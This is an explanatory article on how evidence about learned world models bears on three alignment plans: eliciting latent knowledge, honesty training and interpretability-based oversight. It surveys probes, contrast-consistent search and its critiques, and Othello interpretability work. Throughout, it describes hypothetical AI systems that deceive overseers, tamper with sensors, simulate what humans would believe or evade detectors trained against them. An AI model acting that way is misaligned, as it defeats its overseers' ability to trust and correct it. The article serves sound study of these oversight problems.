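# How evidence about learned world models changed which alignment plans seemed viable

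## World models, probes and three plans for trusting AI systems

In research on neural networks, a world model is a network's internal representation of the state of whatever produced its data, and of how that state changes. A network that reads transcripts of a board game has one if it internally tracks where the pieces are after each move. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, without being given boards or maps. But from 2022 on, experimenters found what look like representations of game boards, places, dates and the truth of statements inside networks trained only to predict sequences.

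These results interested people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Overseers mostly judge a system by its outputs, and a capable system could produce outputs that only look good. An internal record of the real situation would give overseers more evidence. Researchers have planned to use such a record in three ways: getting the model to report information it holds about things nobody can check, training it to output only statements it represents as true, and inspecting its internals for signs of danger.

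### Activations and world models

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A transformer, the design behind current chatbots, keeps a running total for each token (a word or part of a word) in the input. The total is itself a list of numbers, and every layer adds its result to it. A small research model might use 512 numbers per token, and a large one many thousands. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

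Good predictions alone do not show that these numbers describe anything. A network could instead predict well by memorising what *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols that reflects nothing of the process behind them. The difference should matter most in unfamiliar cases, where correlations can fail but a correct model of the process would not. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game.

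Their definition therefore concerns internals and ignores accuracy. Let w be the state of the world and α the process of observing it, so that the network receives α(w) as input. Let f₁ be the network's computation up to some layer. The activations at that layer contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least approximately, where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In their illustration the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner: w is a real living room, α is a camera, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan.

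This is only meaningful under two conditions. First, the function g has to be simple, often linear, because a complicated enough g could do all the modelling itself. Second, no equally simple function can be able to recover φ(w) directly from the raw input. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. A network given such counts as input may therefore "represent" these things without having learned them.

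Li and colleagues leave out how the state changes when something acts on it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the wider literature, between world models used to understand the present situation and those used to predict the next one. An overseer who wants to know whether something is actually true most needs the first kind.

### Probes and directions

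The function g is what researchers call a probe. To train one, a researcher collects inputs with known answers (say, game positions in which a certain square is or is not occupied), runs the network on each, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a small classifier to those records. In the linear case its prediction is

ŷ = softmax(W h + b),

where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The fitting adjusts only W and b, and the network itself stays frozen. A test on fresh examples then shows how well the probe does.

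Whether 85% is a good score depends on the comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so a probe should score higher on a trained network than on a random one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced another check, which is to train the probe again with randomly assigned labels. A probe that still scores well must be memorising, so the gap between its two scores, called its selectivity, is more informative than the original score alone. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complicated ones.

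The other reason for preferring linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that networks encode features as directions in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activations would lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness". If v is the direction for some feature and h is the activation vector, the projection v·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of v to h should push the model's behaviour towards that feature.

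*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form covers all the features a network uses, and there are good counterexamples to it. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network encodes a word's position in concentric layers. The weak form covers only some features. It has many confirming cases and is very hard to refute. However, a success with one feature in one model does not carry over to another feature or to a later model. Alignment researchers therefore have to test whether truth, or an intention to deceive, lies along a direction in the particular model they are studying.

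### What an intervention adds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy in one network design fell from 82% to 61%. These were small networks of types older than the transformer, but the reasoning does not depend on their size or type.

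Interventions address this gap. The researcher edits the activations in the middle of a computation and checks whether the output changes as it should. One version deletes what the probe found, replacing h with

h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v,

which removes the part of h along the probe's direction v and leaves the rest alone. Another version, activation patching, copies the part along v from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second output shifts towards the property that only the first input had, the network was using the copied information. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues edited a network's record of a single square and checked whether its predicted moves fitted the altered board.

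Early results were mixed. Belinkov describes one study in which edits guided by a probe improved a language model's subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing information that a probe could accurately detect did not reliably cause a large drop in performance. The second kind of result is hard to interpret because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a network can hold a redundant copy of the information or reach the same answer another way, and the removal itself can be incomplete or damage neighbouring information. An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a failed intervention is that it doesn't.

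### Eliciting latent knowledge

The first of the three plans is slightly older than the Othello experiments. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, which guards a diamond. The AI that operates it uses a learned predictor, which takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show next. A second model, trained on human judgments, rates that video, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video rates well.

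Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and would get the same rating. Adding cameras helps until the search finds a way to fool all of them. The predictor has to forecast what a tampered camera will show, and it could hardly do that without representing the tampering somewhere. The model "knows" about an event in the sense that it correctly predicts the event's observable consequences. This knowledge is latent because it does not appear in the video.

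An obvious remedy is to attach a second output to the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it then answers the hard questions honestly. But two very different reporters would give the right answers in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

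| Is the diamond still there? | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place, clear view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Stolen behind a flawless fake image | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Training penalises a reporter when its answers differ from the labels people supply. Wherever people can tell what happened, the translator and the simulator both give the labelled answer, so they have the same loss and training does not favour either. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the translator. A probe trained on human labels is also a small reporter, so it may have picked out either the model's representation of the truth or its representation of what people would believe.

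Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model that checks code. Even if every label is correct, the labels cannot distinguish a model that learned "is this code correct?" from a simulator that learned "would the engineer call this code correct?" The two give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that performs optimally under all conditions becomes the simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but fallible elsewhere, a method that does not favor any of several equally capable models may still produce the simulator, though the theorem does not establish how often. It also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which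 makes the problem easier than ARC's.

The two reporters behave the same way in training but work differently internally, since one uses the predictor's model of the room and the other needs only the video and the actions. Evidence about internals is therefore relevant to ELK. In theoretical work, ARC proposed several training penalties to exploit this difference and described a counterexample to each.

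### Honesty training and interpretability-based oversight

Honesty training aims to make a model's statements match what it represents as true. Ordinary language-model training instead teaches a model to predict likely text, which can be false because people often write false things, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes. By the 2021 definitions quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a truthful AI states only what is true, while an honest one states only what it believes and so can be wrong. This distinction mattered in an experiment from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained a language model to admit whether its previous answer had been true, using questions it consistently got wrong. The honesty mostly failed to spread to other situations when the trained admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's apparent belief. Training on admissions that matched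 the belief but contradicted the facts restored much of that spread. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical proposal of building honesty in from the start. It would mark most training text as "someone claimed x", so that the model estimates the probability of x itself instead of imitating the claim, and would never reward the model for the effects of its answers. The paper gives requirements for the marking step but no finished algorithm.

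Interpretability-based oversight means judging whether a model is safe partly by inspecting its internals. It is appealing because the alternatives are weak. Developers now rely heavily on training with human ratings and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but Barez and colleagues argue that neither is reliable against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. An overseer with a reliable probe for deceptive intent could flag such a model before release or block individual answers. However, Barez and colleagues accept current probes for early detection, triage and finding hypotheses to test by intervention, but list evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses.

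### Four requirements

Each plan assumes something about what goes on inside a model. Four requirements cover the assumptions:

1. Existence: the model represents the fact in question, and not just what people would say about it.
2. Simple form: a probe or a similarly simple tool can recover that fact from the activations without doing the modelling itself.
3. Use: the model's behaviour depends on the representation that the tool reads.
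4. Survival: the reading stays accurate under training pressure, including training that rewards the model for satisfying its overseers.

ELK needs the system to have a world model, because the direct translator needs a model to translate. The model's form need only be simple enough that translating it is easier to learn than simulating a person. It also matters that the system uses this model, because its answers should come from the same model that drives its predictions. Finally, ELK needs survival. Christiano and colleagues observe that if training settles on the human simulator, the SmartVault again has an incentive to tamper with its sensors.

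Honesty training doesn't require anyone to locate the representation, so its simple form matters only if it helps training find the right connection. Its existence and use matter a great deal. If a model's statements matched one internal record but its actions depended on another, the model would seem honest but tell its overseers little about what it was going to do. Survival is also a problem, because the people who reward honest statements can be fooled.

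Oversight most needs simple form, because a person or a tool has to read the representation. Use matters less, because a detector works as long as its signal accompanies the danger, whether or not the signal helps cause it. But relying on a signal that only accompanies the danger makes the fourth requirement harder to meet. If developers train a model against the detector, or keep choosing models that pass it, the signal can disappear while the danger remains. Probe accuracy is evidence on the first two requirements, and interventions are evidence on the third. Both experiments are usually done on a frozen network, so they don't test the fourth.

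## The view that a model's beliefs can be found without human labels

A probe trained on human labels, like ARC's reporter, may learn what people would believe instead of what is true. In December 2022 Collin Burns, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, proposed doing without the labels. He thought that truth has enough structure for a search through a model's activations to find it. He and three co-authors published a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a first demonstration.

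### Burns's argument

Burns imagined a future language model, GPT-n, that learns to predict news articles from their dates of publication. If it became good at predicting articles not yet written, it would in an important sense have a superhuman world model, but nobody knew even in principle how to recover its beliefs. If developers trained it on human judgments of truth, they would have to either restrict it to claims people can check or accept false claims that people can't catch. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) add that larger models alone probably won't fix this, because the problem is the training objective. Burns made the large simplifying assumption that the model isn't actively trying to obscure its representations.

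Burns also had a methodological reason for avoiding labels. It is hard to treat an experiment on a 2022 model as evidence about a superhuman one if the method depends on human labels, because at some point people can no longer supply them. A method that never uses labels doesn't have this limit, so its success on questions people can check is some evidence about questions they can't. Burns avoided the model's own answers for a similar reason, since a language model's outputs mostly predict what a person would write. He conceded that the analogy between 2022 models and superhuman ones was imperfect, because a 2022 model might represent only what a human would say is true, while a superhuman one might also represent what the model itself takes to be true.

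Networks tend to learn features that help with prediction, and truth should be one of them, because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. If the linear representation hypothesis holds for truth, a simple search could find it without human labels. Truth also follows a logical rule, that if a statement is true then its negation is false, and Burns expected few other features to behave like that.

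This leaves the question of whether a model would represent the truth of claims that no human can judge. Suppose someone gave GPT-n a list of extremely hard questions with their correct answers, followed by one more question of the same kind. Burns expected a good enough predictor to continue with the correct answer, and thought it would need to represent which answers are correct to do so. If it didn't do this by default, he thought developers could probably prompt or train it to. He put the probability of this at about 75 to 80%. Paul Christiano replied that he also thought it more likely than not, but that the real question was how simple the representation would be.

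GPT-n would still represent what people believe, since it has to predict what they write. Burns argued that it should consistently represent only a few such "truth-like" features. It is often useful for the model to represent whether a claim is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely useful to represent whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt mentions him. A search could therefore list the candidates one at a time, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. Burns expected that one to three more bits of information would then be enough to identify the model's own beliefs. Needing even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not have worried him much.

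If there are only two candidates for the feature that represents the model's beliefs, one bit of information is enough to choose between them, and Burns suggested a way to get it without labels. The method uses questions so hard that only a superhuman model could answer them. Because people don't know the answers, the feature for "what a human would say" should be near 50%, while the feature for "what the model believes" should be close to 0 or 100%. The feature with values closer to 0 or 100% is then taken to be the model's own.

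A feature for "what a misaligned AI would say" would also be confident, and Burns had a more tentative idea for telling it apart from the honest one. The two features disagree exactly where the misaligned AI would lie. If lying takes deliberate computation, the activations behind the lying answers should predict those disagreements better than the activations behind the honest ones. He called all of this a rough sketch. It also assumes that every candidate feature represents somebody's view of the question. A feature unrelated to the question could be just as confident on hard cases, and the test would then select it.

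### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions without answers. For each question it builds a contrast pair, where x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is true and x⁻ is false, but the method doesn't receive these labels. The researcher runs the frozen model on both texts and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), normally at the last token.

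The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the difference in wording, CCS normalises the activations by subtracting the average of each group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average over all the texts ending in "Yes" and μ⁻ the average over those ending in "No". If "Yes" is correct for about half of the questions, each group contains as many true texts as false ones, so the subtraction leaves the difference between true and false in place.

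A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true,

p = σ(θ·φ̃ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two halves of a pair, the losses are

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²  and  confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss penalises the probe when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The probe could avoid this penalty by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence loss penalises it unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

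Take a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, which makes 0.05 in total. Some other pairs for comparison:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
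| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85, which counts as "Yes". Swapping the two numbers gives 0.15, which counts as "No", but the loss is the same. The losses therefore sort statements into two groups without determining which group is true.

Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell by logic alone which group contains the true statements. If two statements land in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so the statement that both are true must be false, and whichever group it lands in is the false one. In their experiments, they instead tried calling each group the true one on the test set and kept the more accurate choice, so the evaluation used one bit of information from the correct labels.

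### What the method recovered

They tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering reviews, article topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with the model's own zero-shot answers (given without worked examples), after adjusting the threshold so that each of the two options came out half the time. An ordinary supervised probe served as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. They excluded the sixth, T0, from the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

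| Model | Zero-shot answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average gain was 4 points, about a quarter of the distance to the supervised probe. Most of it came from T5, and the average gain over the other four models was just under 2 points. GPT-J, the only one of the five built like a modern chatbot, reached 61.7%. So CCS was far from a reliable way to read these models' knowledge. Still, it was surprising that it worked without labels, and some of the supporting results were stronger than the main one. CCS was about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as zero-shot answers. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, so it had not just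 picked up some quirk of reviews.

Another experiment is good evidence that CCS does more than repeat a model's output. Burns and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, on Amazon reviews. Their prompts had no blank to fill and put the label in the middle, so the output at the last token was unlikely to concern the label. Answers read from that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate.

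The most relevant case for alignment is a model that represents one thing and outputs another. Burns and colleagues tried to create this case with a misleading prompt made up of questions and absurd answers, such as the claim that telescopes work by eye beams. The prompt hardly affected most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

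A version of the prompt with correct answers had much the same effect, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted UnifiedQA's output, although the result looks like a model that still "knows" the answer after a prompt has led it into errors. With the prefix of absurd answers, many of the model's most likely next words were numbers, presumably because several of those answers were numbers. The robustness also depended on which activations the probe used. On activations from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that generates the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The test shows that CCS can stay accurate with some confusing prompts, but it gives little evidence about a model that knows the answer and deliberately states another. Burns said that he had not shown CCS could detect lies or separate a model's beliefs from what a human would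 say.

### Random directions and twenty probes

Because the scoring keeps the better of two assignments, 50% is the wrong baseline. Flipping a coin for each of 400 test questions would score about 52% on average, and random directions in activation space can do much better. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), AI safety researcher Fabien Roger scored untrained probes with random weights in the same way as CCS. They averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets.

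CCS still beat random directions. Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95%, as CCS did on those datasets, cuts the errors to a fifth. He also took the success of random directions as a sign that truth is a prominent feature. Roger confirmed that a single CCS probe could be used on all the datasets a model was good at, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Roger's other results were less favourable. He ran CCS twenty times on the same activations, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly; on UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% to 91% when he blocked the original direction. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, not the one to three Burns had in mind.

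Burns argued that twenty directions need not mean twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes will separate them, and the probes may all give the same answers. He pointed to another of Roger's experiments, in which removing one direction, the line from the average false statement to the average true one, brought both CCS and supervised probes down to about 50% accuracy. Commenters noted that simple geometry can produce this result even in data that doesn't come from a neural network, so it is weak evidence about the number of features. Burns seems right that counting directions doesn't show how many features there are. His argument would be weaker if two probes both satisfied the losses but gave different answers.

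Roger also tested whether the probes' outputs were logically consistent on questions outside the training set. Sometimes their loss was above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4, because they confidently rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. The final answers were still mostly correct, since the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ can be on the correct side of 0.5 even when one of the two is badly wrong. But it is hard to say that such a probe has found a consistent set of beliefs.

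### Banana, Shed and Alice

A team at Google DeepMind supplied the disagreeing probes, first on paper and then in experiments. The proof in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is short. Take any yes-no property h of a question, for example whether it has an even number of words, and let h(q) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

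p⁺ = h(q)  and  p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

A probe that outputs "Yes" for every question with an even number of words and "No" for the rest gets the best possible score. It outputs "No" for "Are cats mammals?" because the question has three words. Its two outputs for each question always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero.

A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions flips the probe's answers to those questions without changing its loss. For instance, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 1 the same as those near 0, and with this correction both pairs have a total loss of 0.02. Choosing the right set of questions can therefore turn any probe into one that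 gives any desired pattern of answers at the same loss.

The theorems concern functions in general, but a linear probe can respond to the number of words only if the activations encode it linearly, and training might miss that direction even if it exists. The theorems therefore don't contradict Burns's claim that few features *in a real model* would behave like truth. But they show that the losses alone can't identify knowledge, so the claim depends on which features models happen to represent prominently.

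Farquhar and colleagues tested that next, mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked for the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each contrast pair. Label-free probes identified the sentiment well without the extra word. With it, they scored 50% on sentiment, and a substantial number of the CCS probes could tell Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy. Whether a CCS probe learned the sentiment or the added word depended only on its random starting values. A supervised probe could still recover the sentiment, so the information was still in the activations.

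It isn't obvious how a linear probe can do this. If its output depended only on the extra word, p⁺ and p⁻ would be equal for every pair and the consistency loss would be high. The probe needs a direction that puts "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" on one side and the other two combinations on the opposite side. The DeepMind researchers later said they had seen such directions in visualisations they left out of the paper.

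Real datasets don't have random words like "Banana" added to the end, so the researchers also tried a more natural addition. A character called Alice gave her opinion of each review ("Alice thinks it is positive"), again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the confusion between a model's beliefs and someone else's that worried Burns, but the paper points out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

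The subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the text. Her task was to name the topic of a passage, and the worked examples described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on companies and gave correct answers on other topics. The rest gave the correct topic throughout, and again only the probes' random starting points differed. This result applies widely to CCS, because the losses favour neither kind of probe. It is weaker evidence that CCS confuses truth with a character's opinion, because each prompt ended with the words "Alice says" and a choice, and a probe that follows Alice is arguably right about whether that sentence is true.

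The effects also varied between models and methods. On Flan-T5, which was further trained to follow instructions, the probes followed Alice's explicit opinion only after it was repeated several times, and the anti-capitalist prompt didn't affect accuracy. On Chinchilla, half of the CCS probes did not give the correct topic, but simpler label-free methods mostly did.

A last experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no added distraction. The label-free methods were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. A user could find out which prompt works better only by checking the answers against labels.

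Farquhar and colleagues also disputed the idea that truth-like features are few. They argued that a model predicts internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that all of these beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own. This is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate it, and neither side has counted the truth-like features in a model. When Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset meant to make CCS discover the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy.

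### Which part of the method does the work

Burns's case relied on the logical structure of truth, which CCS encodes in its consistency loss. The original results already gave some reason to doubt that this loss was important. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, on the differences between the two halves of each pair. This method uses neither of CCS's two losses, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

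Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two CCS losses separately on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. On five datasets where CCS did well, accuracy was 87 to 100% with both losses, 81 to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60 to 70% with the consistency loss alone. They traced this to the confidence loss pushing the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In well-made contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions, but where something else varies more, the confidence loss pushes the probe away from truth.

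Logic is still used to build the data, because someone has to construct pairs in which exactly one text is true, but the search doesn't use it. Schouten and Bloem suggest requiring the two halves of a pair to be opposite relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. A formula can then solve the problem, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, and accuracy stays similar. The method still needs pairs that differ mainly in truth.

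*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the datasets also helped because Burns and colleagues had balanced the correct answers between "Yes" and "No", which nobody could do for questions without known answers. If nearly all the "Yes" texts are true, subtracting each group's average can remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording.

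### Label-free methods on newer models

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which Roger co-authored, reports the most demanding tests so far. It applied CCS and several other methods to Llama 3.1, a newer family of Meta models. When a character in the prompt randomly endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians, CCS mostly sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. The Banana and Shed tests showed the same pattern, but political leaning is a feature found in real data.

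Imbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS got worse when all the maths solutions it was trained on were correct, but to the researchers' surprise it did about as well as before, or better, when all were incorrect. In a more realistic test, methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99 or 100% safe. No label-free method exceeded 0.75 on AUROC, the chance of ranking a random malicious sequence above a random safe one. On the larger Llama model, a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87. On the smaller model this approach reached only 0.67, so training on easy labels isn't dependable either.

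Another of the challenges bears directly on Burns's test for finding the model's own beliefs. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. All the label-free methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the maths, or more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary on Anthropic's research blog, reports that one method ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. The mixture is artificial, and some methods may just have separated maths from politics. Still, Burns's test treats confidence on questions that people can't answer as the mark of knowledge, and these methods were confident on questions that have no correct answer. In actual use, there would be no labels to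 reveal the mistake.

Proponents of label-free methods later changed their approach but kept the same aim. Burns and Roger both co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which describes the 2022 experiments as "simple toy settings". The paper starts from the same premise that pretrained models already have concepts such as truthfulness, and that developers should be able to bring them out where human supervision is unreliable. But its method trains a model on labels generated from the model's own predictions, which Burns had avoided using in 2022 because they mostly reflect what people would say.

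## The view that orderly internals make oversight by interpretability workable

CCS searched for a single feature, truth, but did not reliably distinguish it from other features. Some researchers hoped that if networks store most of what they have learned in a simple, regular form, overseers could learn to read many features, using labels where they have them and checking the readings by intervention. This hope drove much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Two of its best-known researchers are Chris Olah of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind and has publicly explained how his views changed.

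### What an overseer would gain

A deceptive model could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. For this reason, Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one.

The argument only works if people can read the internals. Nanda had reason to expect that they could, because a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and these let a later layer easily pick out any feature that an earlier layer stored as a direction. A linear probe does the same kind of calculation, so if the network stores a feature in the form its later layers can use most easily, an overseer should be able to read it too.

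The features also have to be separable. Suppose that two features have directions u and v, each of length 1, and that the activations contain an amount a of the first and b of the second, so that h = a u + b v. A probe along u then reads

u·h = a + b (u·v).

If the directions are at right angles, u·v is zero and the reading is exact. At 80 degrees, u·v is about 0.17, so a strong second feature looks like a faint trace of the first. Some of this interference is unavoidable because networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Nanda thinks a slightly contaminated direction is good enough for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, but not for very precise work.

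Finally, what researchers learn about one network has to carry over to others, or they would start over with every new model. If all these conditions held well enough, researchers might list every feature in a model and check whether any relate to dangerous capabilities or intentions. Nanda called this most ambitious version of oversight by interpretability "enumerative safety".

### Othello as a test

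A prominent 2022 result seemed to count against the idea that networks represent features as simple directions. Li and colleagues' Othello network had an internal record of the board, and editing that record changed the network's moves, but only non-linear probes could read it well. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the Othello paper, expected that the network really did store the board in a non-linear form. Olah predicted that it stored some simpler features linearly and that the probe computed the board from them. Nanda leaned towards Olah's view but thought the successful edits were moderate evidence for Wattenberg's. He wrote in 2023 that a truly non-linear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability.

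Olah was right. Nanda found that the network recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe trained to find black pieces on every move can't use a direction that keeps reversing. Linear probes worked when Nanda trained them to find "mine" and "theirs" instead, and he could change the network's moves by flipping one coordinate.

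He took this as moderate evidence that models in practice represent features linearly. He had been sceptical of probing and was pleasantly surprised by how well simple probes worked. But he called it speculative to extend the result to language models, because Othello has far fewer possible states than language and a definite right answer, and the network was probably larger than the game required. He considered the interventions the weakest part of his work because he had to adjust some settings and had tried them only on individual cases.

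The test is still better evidence than one more successful probe would have been, since informed people disagreed about the outcome beforehand. It also showed that an orderly representation can go unnoticed. The model represented the board in a simple form, but capable researchers missed it because they were looking for black and white pieces. Othello has few other categories to try, while an overseer looking for deception would have many more.

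### Concepts that different networks share

A related idea is that the right categories will often be ones people already have. Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that a wide range of learning systems, including people, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the world itself has convenient summaries. For example, to predict how a gas will push on a piston, it's enough to know the pressure, and the position of each molecule hardly matters.

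Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise in 2025. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data and Λ a summary. The summary is "natural" if

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and
- either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

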